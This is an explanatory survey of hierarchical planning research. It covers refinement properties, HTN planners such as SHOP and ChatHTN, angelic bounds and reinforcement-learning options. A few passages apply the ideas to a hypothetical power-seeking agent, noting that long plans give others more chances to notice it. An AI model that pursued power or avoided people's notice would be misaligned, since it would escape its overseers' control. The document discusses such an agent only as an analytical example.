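Suppose the planner deals with the big disk first and ignores the small one. Its abstract plan is to move the big disk from A to C. To refine this plan, it adds moves of the small disk from A to B beforehand and from B to C afterwards. Any abstract plan can be refined this way, so the hierarchy has the downward refinement property. For example, if the planner had chosen to move the big disk from A to B and then to C, it could still move the small disk out of the way before each step, because nothing ever rests on the small disk.

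Now suppose the planner deals with the small disk first. The obvious abstract plan is to move it from A straight to C. The planner may then add moves of the big disk but may not move the small one again. The big disk is stuck under the small one before that move and cannot go to C without landing on it afterwards, so this plan cannot be refined. The longer plan of moving the small disk from A to B and then to C can be refined, because the big disk can move to C in between. The hierarchy therefore lacks the downward refinement property, and the planner has to give up its first plan and find the longer one.

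Bacchus and Yang devised a test for the property. For every pair of actions that could follow one another in an abstract plan, it checks whether a short sequence of lower-level actions can connect them without disturbing anything settled higher up. If every pair passes, the planner can fill any gap it meets, so the hierarchy has the property. A hierarchy can fail the test and still have the property, for example because some gaps need long sequences. Bacchus and Yang found that ALPINE's hierarchies pass in three domains where Knoblock had reported large reductions in search, including the Tower of Hanoi and the machine shop. Ordered monotonicity alone does not ensure this, so ALPINE may have done well there largely because abstract plans in those problems happened to be easy to refine.

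### How the cost depends on the chance of refinement

Most hierarchies fall between the two orderings of the disks, with only some abstract plans that can be refined. Bacchus and Yang's model describes them with two more numbers. The refinement probability, $p$, is the chance that the planner can refine a given plan to the next level down. $B$ is the number of different refinements available for a plan. The model assumes that the problem has a solution, that gaps are short and do not interact, and that each plan's chance of being refinable is independent of the others. When the planner cannot refine a plan, it goes back up and tries another.

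| Refinement probability | How the work grows as levels are added |
|---|---|
| $p = 1$ (downward refinement property) | in proportion to $d$ |
| between $1/B$ and 1 | in proportion to $d$, multiplied by roughly $pB$ for each extra level |
| $p = 1/B$ | in proportion to $d$ times the number of levels |
| below $1/B$ | in proportion to $d$ |

Search takes little computation when hardly any abstract plans can be refined, because wrong plans fail before the planner has done much work on them. In *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, Bacchus and Yang (1992) consider this case of little practical use, because most abstract plans have so many possible refinements that $p$ is rarely below $1/B$. Search takes more computation at intermediate values of $p$. Bacchus and Yang call this region a phase boundary and compare it with results on other hard problems, where the most difficult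 cases tend to lie between those with very many solutions and those with very few.

For example, let $p = 0.5$ and $B = 1{,}000$. The model's equations give about 4.5 million sequences for the plan of 27 actions, instead of 13,000. With six levels and 729 actions, they give about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ instead of 364,000, which would take the computer nearly six months. This is still far below the $10^{729}$ sequences of a blind search, but the average number of sequences now grows exponentially with the number of levels.

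It can also grow exponentially with plan length if $B$ does not stay fixed. If the planner can fill each gap in two ways, a plan with nine gaps has 512 refinements and one with 27 gaps has about 134 million. Using one value of $B$ for every level leaves out this growth.

However, the model overestimates how much search is needed if plans fail independently. To work out how long the planner spends in a dead end, Bacchus and Yang assume the plan at the top of it is refinable with the usual probability $p$. But when half of all plans are refinable and each has 1,000 refinements, a refinable plan will almost never lead to a dead end, since all 1,000 would have to fail. Nearly every dead end is therefore a plan that fails immediately. The planner would then try about two plans at each level below the top, and the search for 27 actions would take about 25,000 sequences rather than 4.5 million.

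The higher figures are more realistic when failures share a cause that doesn't show up until the lowest level. Suppose the founder's product needs a licence she cannot get, but she has left licences to be worked out with the details. She might try every combination of premises, staff and suppliers before realising that the product was the problem. The amount of search a poor hierarchy wastes therefore depends on how late mistakes show up, as well as on how many abstract plans are wrong.

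### Moving likely failures up the hierarchy

Bacchus and Yang built a program called HIGHPOINT to reveal such mistakes earlier. It starts with the orderings of levels that ALPINE allows. For each pair of levels, it generates random pairs of actions that could follow one another and gives a planner a limited time to connect them. The share of successes is its estimate of $p$. This estimate can be too high for a whole plan, because the planner must fill every gap. If half of all doors open, only one route in eight through three doors is usable. If the estimate for two levels is too low in either order, HIGHPOINT merges them. It orders the remaining levels so that refinement is more likely to succeed further down, where a failure would waste more work.

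They compared HIGHPOINT with ALPINE in three simulated domains. In the first, a robot had to pull or carry boxes between rooms, and some doors would not open. ALPINE left doors until last, so the planner worked out how to attach or load each box before it checked whether the route was open. HIGHPOINT moved doors up the hierarchy to just below rooms, and the planner solved problems almost twice as fast.

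In the second domain, the task was to print files, but many of the computers and printers were too far from a power outlet. HIGHPOINT merged the level for switching a device on with the level for plugging it in, which made planning more than three times as fast. In the third domain, the task was to fly cargo through a series of airports, only a few of which could transfer it between terminals. HIGHPOINT merged all the levels that mattered into one, which effectively removed the hierarchy and made planning about four times as fast.

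HIGHPOINT takes longer than ALPINE to produce a hierarchy, but it soon made up the extra time over a series of problems, and sometimes within a single large one. When every door opened, the two programs produced the same hierarchy, so the extra checking brought no benefit. Bacchus and Yang chose how many doors and airports would be unusable, so we cannot infer from the speed-ups how often ordinary problems have this difficulty. The transport result does show that a hierarchy can slow a planner down even when the problem divides neatly into levels, a possibility the linear formula does not account for.

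### Hierarchies that produce long plans

A hierarchy can make a plan quick to find but slow to carry out. In *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson cite their 1995 result that Knoblock's method of generating hierarchies can speed up search exponentially, but on some problems leads to plans exponentially longer than the shortest ones. This is consistent with Knoblock's tests, in which ALPINE shortened PRODIGY's plans, because the 1995 result is about what can happen on unfavourable problems. Bäckström and Jonsson add that few abstraction methods, if any, are guaranteed to save time.

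In the Tower of Hanoi, small detours can make a plan much longer. Moving a disk by way of the spare peg takes two moves instead of one, and a planner that accepts any working abstract plan might choose to do this. It must then move the smaller disks out of the way twice instead of once, and it may take detours with them too. If every disk always takes the detour, $n$ disks take $3^n - 1$ moves instead of $2^n - 1$, so ten disks take 59,048 moves instead of 1,023. A planner can avoid this by looking for the shortest plan at each level, but the shortest abstract plan does not always have the shortest refinement. For an agent seeking power, a plan many times longer than necessary would use more resources and give others more chances to notice.

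### Abstract states that match nothing real

Ignoring detail can also add possibilities that do not exist. In *The computational complexity of avoiding spurious states in state space abstraction*, Zilles and Holte (2010) studied spurious states, which are abstract states from which the goal seems reachable even though they do not correspond to any real state from which it is. An abstract plan that passes through a spurious state cannot be refined into a real plan.

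Zilles and Holte's main example is a version of the Blocks World, a standard test problem in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks. With seven blocks and four places on the table, there are 604,800 possible arrangements. Zilles and Holte simplified the problem by ignoring what is on top of blocks 1 to 4. This reduced the real arrangements to 89,400 abstract states, but it also added 1,221,320 spurious states that match no real arrangement. The simplified problem therefore had 1,310,720 states, more than twice as many as the original.

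To see where they come from, imagine all seven blocks in one stack. Blocks 7, 6, 5 and 4 are at the bottom, in that order, and blocks 1, 2 and 3 are on top of block 4. In the real problem, the agent cannot move block 4 because other blocks are resting on it. The simplified problem leaves out that fact, so the agent can take block 4 off block 5 and put it on block 3. The simplified description also leaves out what is on top of block 3, so the position of block 4 is lost. In the resulting state, block 5 is clear at the top of the stack and the other three places on the table are empty, so blocks 1 to 4 must be floating in the air. People make a similar mistake when they forget they have already spent some money and plan to spend it again.

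Spurious states do harm even when the planner never tries to refine an abstract plan. In *Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction*, Bäckström and Jonsson describe a second major use of abstraction, calculating heuristics. The planner solves the simplified problem and uses the length of that solution to estimate how far away the real goal is. Spurious states can create shortcuts that make the goal look closer than it is, so the planner wastes time on states that only seem promising.

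Zilles and Holte tried a standard automatic filter, which looks for pairs of facts that cannot both be true. It left only 1,541 spurious states, about 0.1% of the original number, but the estimates did not improve because the states that created the shortcuts were among them. Filters that they wrote by hand for this problem removed another 941. On 100 random problems, the search examined an average of 361,861 nodes with the automatic filter, 319,325 with the handmade filters added, and 287,954 with no spurious states. The 1,541 states that the automatic filter missed therefore made the search 26% longer. Removing all spurious states is not routine, since Zilles and Holte proved that even checking whether an abstraction contains any is computationally hard in general.

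## Planning by breaking named tasks into subtasks

ABSTRIPS and ALPINE leave out details and then have to search for the steps that put them back. People who know a job well seldom search like this, because they remember how to do it. Someone who has flown before knows that flying involves buying a ticket and getting to the airport. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning gives a program this kind of knowledge. Earl Sacerdoti, who wrote ABSTRIPS, built one of the first HTN planners in 1975. Researchers have since used the method to plan military operations, control drones and win the world computer bridge championship.

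### Tasks, methods and constraints

An HTN planner starts from a task (an activity to carry out) rather than only from a goal (a state to reach). *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives the example of a round trip to New York. The traveller ends where she began, so a description of the final state would not distinguish the trip from staying at home.

A primitive task is one that the agent can carry out directly, and an operator lists its preconditions and effects. A compound task has to be broken down into subtasks. A method states which compound task it breaks down, when it applies and what the subtasks are. One task can have several methods, such as going by plane, car or train for the task of getting to New York.

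A task network is a collection of tasks with constraints on how the planner may arrange them. In another of Erol and colleagues' examples, someone travels from Washington to Las Vegas, sees a show, gets rich and goes home. The journeys must come first and last, but the other two tasks can come in either order. A traveller who wants to get rich before the show can add an ordering constraint. Other constraints require a fact to hold before, after or between particular tasks.

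In ordinary planning, any sequence of actions that reaches the goal is a solution. An HTN planner accepts only the plans that it can derive from its methods. For example, if someone who cannot drive needs to be in New York, an ordinary planner might consider driving lessons. Whoever writes the methods for an HTN planner can prevent this by making the driving method apply only to people with a licence. The restriction reduces the search, but it also prevents the planner from finding good solutions that its methods leave out.

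### How SHOP plans a journey

Dana Nau and colleagues published SHOP, the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner, in 1999. It plans tasks in the order in which the agent will carry them out, so it always knows what the state will be when a task begins. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, set out the standard procedure, which repeatedly takes the first task on a list:

1. If the task is primitive and its preconditions hold, the planner adds it to the plan and updates the state.
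2. If the task is compound, the planner finds a method that applies and replaces the task with the method's subtasks.
3. If neither is possible, the planner returns to an earlier choice and tries another method.

The lecture slides in Linköping University's *Hierarchical Task Networks* (2018) describe a travel task with three methods. Suppose that distance determines which one applies:

| Method | Applies to | Subtasks |
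|---|---|---|
| On foot | up to 2 km | walk |
| By taxi | 2 to 100 km | get a taxi, ride, pay the driver |
| By plane | over 100 km | buy a ticket, travel to the airport, fly, travel from the other airport |

For the ice cream trip from Cambridge to Lugo, the list starts with one task, "travel from the office to the shop". Only the plane method applies, so SHOP replaces this task with the method's four subtasks. Buying a ticket is primitive, so SHOP adds it to the plan. "Travel to the airport" is compound, so SHOP needs a method for it. If the airport is 10 km away, only the taxi method applies, and SHOP adds its three actions. It then adds the flight. If the arrival airport is 90 km from the shop, SHOP uses the taxi method again.

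The finished plan has eight primitive actions. If ten actions were available at each step, a blind search would cover 100 million sequences of that length. SHOP considered three methods for each of three travel tasks and never undid a choice. The methods had ruled out almost every sequence before the search began.

They can also exclude the only solution. If the traveller has cash for one taxi but not two, SHOP fails at the second "pay the driver". It goes back through its choices, finds no other method that applies, and reports that no plan exists, even if a bus runs from the airport to the shop. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues note that planners of this type can also miss a solution by choosing a method that loops forever.

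In their 1999 tests, Nau and colleagues found that SHOP was several orders of magnitude faster than Blackbox, a general-purpose planner, and several times faster than TLPlan. They had written SHOP in Lisp, while the other two planners ran in C, which is usually faster. Unlike Blackbox, both SHOP and TLPlan used handwritten advice about each type of problem. The much smaller gap between SHOP and TLPlan suggests that most of SHOP's lead over Blackbox came from this advice.

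### Why the formalism does not make planning easy

Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning in general is undecidable, so no program can correctly determine, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. A program that works through all the possible decompositions will eventually find a plan if there is one, but it may search forever if there is none.

This is surprising because the problems they studied have a finite number of states. In ordinary planning, a plan that visits the same state twice contains a loop that the planner can cut out, so it needs to examine only a finite number of plans. An HTN planner cannot always cut out loops, because a task such as a round trip may require the agent to return to a state it has already visited.

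The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of letters. Each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, much as a method replaces a task with subtasks. No program can determine, for every pair of grammars, whether they generate a string in common. Erol and colleagues turned each grammar into a compound task and made the two tasks alternate, so that whenever the first produces a letter, the second must use up the same letter. A plan exists exactly when the grammars share a string, so no program can determine, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists.

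The proof works because the subtasks of one task can alternate with those of the other. If the tasks are totally ordered, the agent finishes each one before it starts the next, and the problem becomes decidable. These are the results for problems in which each fact is simply true or false:

| Restriction on the tasks | How hard it is to determine whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
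| No task can lead back to itself through its subtasks | Decidable |
| Total order | Exponential time is enough, but at least as hard as ordinary planning |
| At most one compound task in each network, with a fixed place in the order | PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning |
| Only primitive tasks, in a fixed order | Polynomial time |

Small changes to the structure of a hierarchical planning problem can make planning undecidable. *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems* (Tang and Bercher, 2026) starts with problems in which each network has at most one compound task, which comes last. Planning is no harder after either of two changes: letting the initial network contain several compound tasks, or letting some methods put the compound task first instead of last. Both changes together make planning undecidable.

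Erol and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any ordinary planning problem as an HTN problem with a single compound task. Each action has a method that performs it and then repeats the task, and one further method ends the task. These methods allow every possible sequence of actions, so the planner has as much to search as before. A hierarchy of tasks therefore does not reduce search by itself. SHOP plans the trip to Lugo quickly because its methods encode what people already know about travelling.

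An agent that wants power would need methods of similar quality for raising money and winning allies, and it would probably have to pursue several such tasks at once. The undecidability result does not rule this out, because it concerns the hardest problems the formalism can express. It does show that the number of abstract steps in a plan, six in the founder's case, is a poor guide to how hard the plan is to find, because the difficulty depends on what the founder already knows about each step.

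### Proving that an abstract plan will work

A method can apply at the start and still lead to a dead end several steps later, as it did for the traveller with too little cash. A hierarchy without the downward refinement property has the same weakness. One remedy is to give the planner a better description of what each high-level action can achieve. *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions* (Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, 2007) describes such an action by its reachable set, which contains every state the agent could bring about by some way of carrying out the action. "Angelic" refers to the assumption that the agent will choose whichever way suits it best.

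Suppose the traveller has $60 and must keep $20 for the ice cream. A taxi to the airport costs $50 and a bus costs $5, so after "get to the airport" she could have either $10 or $55. The reachable set includes the $55 state, which leaves enough for the ice cream, so the planner can put off choosing between the taxi and the bus.

Exact reachable sets can be hard to compute, so Marthi and colleagues use two approximations. The lower one contains only states the agent can reach. The upper one contains every state it can reach, and perhaps some it cannot. The planner starts from the current state and computes both sets for each step of the abstract plan in turn. If the final lower set contains a goal state, the plan is certain to work. If the final upper set contains none, the plan is certain to fail, and the planner can discard it with all its refinements. Otherwise, the planner has to refine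 part of the plan and check again.

The planner avoids abstract plans that cannot be refined by committing only to those it has proved it can refine. The proof also helps with gaps that interact, because it supplies a reachable state for the end of each step, such as "at the airport with $55". The planner can then fill in each step separately, with that state as its target.

The same approach works for comparing how long plans take. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a Ph.D., which may take millions of actions such as reading a word or striking a key. Nobody could compare two ways of earning one action by action. But if one abstract plan takes at most five years and another takes at least six, the planner can drop the second without working out its details. Wolfe's algorithm, DASH-A*, uses such bounds to find the best plan its hierarchy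 allows, and can do so exponentially faster than earlier algorithms.

*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) gives two conditions under which a planner of this kind never discards the best plan. Every detailed way of carrying out a high-level action must appear in at least one of its refinements, and the true cost must lie between the bounds. Vega-Brown and Roy tested their planner on problems such as guiding a robot through doors that open only when it presses the right switches. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of doors, but the planner found near-optimal routes in problems with $10^{13}$ states.

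However, someone has to supply the bounds. Vega-Brown and Roy point out that finding the exact cost of a high-level action can be as hard as the original planning problem, so they used the geometry of the robot's surroundings to calculate bounds with little computation. The proofs are reliable only if the bounds are true. Loose bounds are still true, but the planner must refine more plans before it can accept or reject them.

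Good bounds would be harder to find for a plan to gain power. The angelic assumption is reasonable when a traveller chooses between a bus and a taxi, but the founder does not choose whether an investor says yes. Her lower set for "raise money" can therefore include only what she could obtain however the investors respond, which may be nothing. She could still plan with probabilities, but without a guarantee that the rest of her plan can go ahead.

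### Where methods come from

Experts have traditionally written the methods by hand, which is slow. Methods are also harder to check and maintain than a plain list of actions. Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge*, add that HTN planners have had few good heuristics. The methods must therefore guide the search as well as describe the tasks, which makes them much harder to write.

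A program can also learn methods from solved examples. HTN-MAKER, which Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter presented in 2008, takes sequences of actions that solved earlier problems, and the preconditions and effects of each compound task. It identifies which parts of a sequence accomplished which task and turns those parts into methods. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) describes HTN-MAKER and two similar systems as dependent on heavily annotated data and expert knowledge.

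Learned methods can also conflict with one another. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues recall that methods learned from a single example always gave correct plans, but methods learned from several examples sometimes combined into plans that did not accomplish the task. They dealt with this by adding a verifier task after each compound task. The verifier task does not change the world, but the planner can continue only if the compound task has had its intended effects.

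Their 2025 system, ChatHTN, uses the same safeguard for suggestions from a language model. It plans as SHOP does until it reaches a task for which no method works. It then sends ChatGPT the task, the current state and the available actions, and asks for a sequence of primitive actions. The planner checks each action's preconditions, and the verifier task checks the result. Any plan ChatHTN returns is therefore correct, provided the descriptions of the actions and tasks are correct.

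Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN on package delivery, housework and search and rescue. They removed either one method or all the methods for one task, and gave the system up to five attempts at each problem. It found a plan every time, usually at the first attempt. The hardest case was the top-level delivery task with one of its two methods missing, which took all five attempts. When the researchers made a problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed a solution, and the planner rejected it.

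ChatHTN did not save what it learned, so it had to query the language model again for every similar task. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) added a way to turn each successful answer into a reusable method. Suppose the model has produced a plan for a drone to rescue Maria from a location called Zulu. The program starts from the intended effect, that Maria is safe, and works backwards through the actions. At each action, it removes the conditions the action brings about and adds the ones it needs. This leaves the conditions that must hold at the start. The program then replaces "Maria" and "Zulu" with variables, so the method also works for rescuing John from another place.

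With the learned methods, the planner called the model less often and solved at least as many problems as before. This saved time, because a call takes several seconds and applying a method takes a few hundred nanoseconds. But success rates were low when the missing method was the one for the whole task, because the model then had to write the entire plan. The learned methods were also narrow. For example, the method the program learned from an example with two survivors was for rescuing exactly two.

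A later version lets the model propose compound subtasks as well as primitive actions. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, used it to compare three ways of learning. In the first, the planner started with no methods and asked the model for help as it worked on the test problems. In the second, it learned beforehand from a small set of practice problems that a human expert had chosen. In the third, it learned from very small practice problems that a program had generated at random. The model solved these problems, a symbolic checker confirmed its solutions, and the planner learned methods for the simplest subtasks before moving on to the tasks that contain them.

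Without any practice, the planner failed on medium and large problems in two of the four domains. The model's breakdowns often worked for the task at hand but ruined a later part of the plan. The planner could not identify which choice had caused the failure, so it went back one step at a time, querying the model again at each step, until it reached its limit of 30 queries. With either kind of practice, it solved these problems too. After the expert's practice problems, it never queried the model during the tests, but choosing such problems takes a lot of expertise and effort. In the factory domain, the automatically generated practice problems averaged 54 facts, while the largest test problems had 2,082.

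The unprepared planner failed in two domains. One of them, Mystery, is the package delivery domain with familiar words replaced by arbitrary ones. The planner could solve delivery problems of the same size when they used words like "truck" and "airplane". This suggests that the model's proposals depended partly on training text about deliveries, and would be less reliable for tasks that few people have written about.

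In all these systems, people had already described the primitive actions and what each compound task should achieve. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025), Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues asked a language model to write the whole planning model, including actions, tasks and methods, from English descriptions of problems in the PlanBench benchmark. Only about 1% of the hierarchical models followed the rules of the planning language, compared with 20% of the models without a hierarchy.

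These figures come from a basic procedure in which the language model could not correct its mistakes. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a newer system in which a language model writes planning models without a hierarchy and revises them with a planner's help. Even with a small Gemma language model, 92.5% of the output followed the rules of the planning language. However, 29.2% of the resulting plans could not be carried out in the problem as described, compared with 8.5% for a larger DeepSeek model.

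A planner can catch errors in a model's form but not errors in how the model describes the world. In one example from Puerta-Merino and colleagues, the language model wrote a method for moving a block to the table but left out the step of lifting the block off the stack. The planner found a plan and reported no error.

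## Options: extended actions in reinforcement learning

The founder cannot choose how an investor will respond, so she has to plan with probabilities. In reinforcement learning, an agent can do this with large steps as well as small ones. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) called the large steps options and showed how to plan with them in any Markov decision process.

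### The parts of an option

An option has three parts, written $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The start set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may begin the option. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each primitive action while the option runs. The stopping condition $\beta$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. For example, a robot can start the option "open the door" in any state where there is a door. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open.

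Because the policy depends on the current state, the robot reaches for the knob again if its hand slips off. A primitive action also counts as an option that always stops after one step. An agent can therefore compare "turn left" with "go to the next room" on the same scale.

To compare them, it uses a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it:

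$$V(s) = \max_{o \in O_s} \Big[\, r^o_s + \sum_{s'} p^o_{ss'}\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the largest discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ if it chooses only among its options, and $O_s$ is the set of options it can start there. The term $r^o_s$ is the discounted reward it expects to collect while option $o$ runs. The sum covers every state $s'$ in which the option might stop, and adds the value of carrying on from each. The weight $p^o_{ss'}$ combines how likely the option is to stop in $s'$ with how long it takes to get there:

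$$p^o_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(o \text{ stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an option that always reaches a certain doorway in five steps gives that doorway a weight of $0.9^5$, or 0.59. If it takes five steps half the time and seven the other half, the weight is 0.53. Together, $r^o_s$ and $p^o_{ss'}$ form the kind of coarse prediction that Botvinick and Weinstein described for buying cinema tickets.

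### Planning room by room

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the saving on a grid of four rooms connected by four doorways. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise. It also has eight doorway options, two for each room, each of which takes it from anywhere in the room to one of the room's two doorways. The goal is one of the doorways.

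The planner starts by giving every state except the goal a value of zero. It then sweeps through all the states, updating each with the Bellman equation, and repeats the sweep until the values settle. With primitive actions alone, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep, so after two sweeps most of the grid still has a value of zero. With the doorway options, the first sweep gives accurate values to every cell in the two rooms next to the goal. The second sweep does the same for the other two rooms, and the planner then has an optimal policy. Each sweep also takes less computation, because the planner compares two options in each state instead of four actions.

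The options suited this task unusually well because they led straight to the goal. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not take the agent there. A planner with both options and primitive actions spread values cell by cell for two sweeps, until the values reached a doorway, and then room by room. By the fourth sweep, it had nearly correct values everywhere.

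The researchers supplied the doorway options and the predictions of where they lead, so the comparison leaves out the work of producing them. Choosing a good set of options is a hard computational problem. Extra options can also slow planning because the planner has to evaluate each one in every state where the agent could start it.

An agent can stop an option early if choosing again has a higher value than continuing, and Sutton and colleagues proved that doing so never lowers its expected reward. The founder could plan as if she will spend six months raising money, and still stop if a customer offers to pay in advance.

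### Which benefit matters most

Options could help an agent in at least three ways. The first is that a plan contains fewer decisions, as in the four rooms.

Options could also help an agent explore. On a large open grid, an agent that picks a new random direction at every step typically ends up about 32 cells from where it started after 1,000 steps. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it typically ends up about 100 cells away.

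When a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which of its earlier choices led to it. This is called credit assignment, and it is easier with ten choices than with a hundred.

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Nachum, Tang and colleagues tried to separate these benefits. Their agents controlled a simulated four-legged robot that had to find its way through a maze or push blocks. In the best hierarchical method, a high-level policy picked a target position every ten steps and a low-level policy moved the legs to reach it. Agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress on the same tasks.

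The researchers then trained an ordinary agent alongside the hierarchical one, taking 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. If large steps made learning itself easier, the ordinary agent should still have done worse. When it learned from rewards summed over three steps rather than one, it did about as well in three of the four tasks and only slightly worse in the maze.

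Nachum and colleagues also built two simple exploration methods with no high-level policy. One trained five ordinary agents and handed control to a random one of them at regular intervals. The other switched at random between an agent that pursued the reward and an agent that walked to random places. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration.

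The agents in these experiments learned by trial and error and did not plan ahead with a model of the world, so the results do not measure how much options reduce search. The experiments also did not test whether skills learned on one task help with the next.

Later work on a different method also found that large steps mattered less than they seemed to. Option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues published in 2017, learns the policies and stopping conditions of its options from reward alone. In the four rooms, agents with more options reached the goal faster, which researchers took as evidence for the value of extended actions. Liu and Jing (2026) tested this in *When Do Options Help?* by forcing every option to stop after one step. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal after training, with attempts cut off at 1,000. In the last column, the agents also took a random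 action 10% of the time during training.

| Number of options | Learned stopping | Stopping after every step | Stopping after every step, with random actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

The first two columns are almost the same, so the improvement did not come from actions that last longer. Liu and Jing traced it to a fault in how option-critic learns. In each state, an option settled on the first action that looked good and then stopped learning. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about three-fifths of the states. Adding options did not make any of them better, but it lowered the chance that all of them were stuck on wrong actions in the same state. In one version of the task, that chance fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. Random actions during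 training fixed the fault directly, and a single option then did better than eight.

In another version, where the only reward came at the goal, learning when to stop an option helped agents with two options and hurt those with eight. These results are for one algorithm, mostly in a grid of 104 cells. They show that a learning agent with options can improve without using them as larger steps. They don't conflict with the savings that Sutton and colleagues found, which came from planning with good options and accurate predictions.

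### Why learned options collapse

Agents that learn options from reward also tend to fall back to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways this happens in option-critic. The options may shrink until each lasts for a single action, or one option may take over the whole task and never stop.

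The reward gives the agent no reason to avoid options that stop too often or never stop. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that an agent can solve any Markov decision process optimally with primitive actions, so options cannot raise the best possible reward. Stopping an option carries no penalty and lets the agent choose again. Option-critic makes an option more likely to stop wherever another option looks better. Liu and Jing note that it never makes an option less likely to stop, because no option can look better than the best one, so stopping becomes more and more frequent. An option that never stops can also earn the highest possible reward, since a single policy can be optimal by itself.

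Options help a limited planner by saving computation and experience, but an ordinary reward function doesn't account for either. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) adds a deliberation cost, which is a penalty for each switch to a new option. The agent then switches only if the new option looks better by more than the penalty. If the penalty is too high, the agent may never switch. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with a learned one that depends on the state and the current option.

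*The Termination Critic* (2019) trains the stopping conditions to make the results of options predictable, instead of training them on reward. This prevented the options from all learning the same policy, even though they all pursued the same reward. A planner also needs predictable results, because it must know where each option is likely to end to use the Bellman equation.

### Subgoals inside a sequence model

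An agent may also be able to learn options by watching others. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the next action in recordings of skilled agents, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the agents' goals.

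In the simpler of two environments, an agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells. It has to step on the colours in a set order, and a wrong colour ends the attempt. The recordings covered sequences of six colours, built from four fixed pairs. The test task was a sequence of twelve colours that combined the pairs in a new order, and the agent was rewarded only for completing the whole sequence. In the other environment, the agent controls the eight joints of a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, on a 4-by-4 grid with four colours. The recordings covered sequences of three colours, and the test required four.

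To check whether the models had learned anything about subgoals, the researchers first trained simple classifiers to identify the current subgoal from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. In the grid, where there were four possible subgoals, the classifiers' accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. Accuracy also increased during an attempt, as the agent's moves gave more evidence of where it was heading.

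They then showed that changing these activations could control behaviour. For each subgoal, they trained a small controller that changed the activations halfway through the network. By switching the controllers on in the right order, they got the model to complete the new, longer sequences with a high success rate, without retraining it. At this stage, they still had to supply the subgoals and their order.

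A second network, the metacontroller, learned to do this without labels. It produces a numerical code $\tilde{z}_t$ for a possible new controller at each step, and a gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines whether the new code replaces the old one:

$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

When the gate $\beta_t$ is close to 0, the current controller stays in place, and when it is close to 1, a new one takes over. The controller therefore works like the policy of an option, and the gate like its stopping condition. During training, the metacontroller had access to each whole recording and learned to improve the model's predictions, with a penalty for codes that carried too much information. It was given no labels for when subgoals changed, but the gate learned to stay shut most of the time and open almost exactly at those moments.

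In the last stage, a new policy, which could see only the past, learned by reinforcement learning to choose the codes. Each code stayed in force until the gate opened. Kobayashi and colleagues call this internal RL. They compared it with GRPO, a standard method for training language models, which they applied to the same pretrained model one action at a time. Choosing single actions, the model completed the test sequence only about once in a million attempts, so GRPO had almost no successes to learn from. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments, while every method they compared it with failed to learn the task within a million attempts.

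Choosing subgoals helps in the grid because it makes chance successes frequent enough to learn from. The test sequence consists of six pairs of colours, so an agent that chose among the four pairs at random and carried out each one perfectly would succeed about once in 4,096 attempts.

The comparisons also suggest that exploration is only part of the benefit. When the metacontroller had to choose a new code at every step, the agent succeeded relatively often at the start but did not improve. Because the reward came only at the end, the agent probably had too many separate choices to assign credit to. This gives credit assignment a larger role than Nachum and colleagues found.

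Normally, the pretrained model was frozen before the metacontroller was trained. In another comparison, the two were trained together, and the result was a familiar collapse: the gate usually opened once at the beginning and never again, and internal RL failed.

The learned controllers often failed. In the ant environment, switching on a code for a particular colour partway through an attempt raised the robot's rate of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in the recordings, the code raised success from 10% to 24%.

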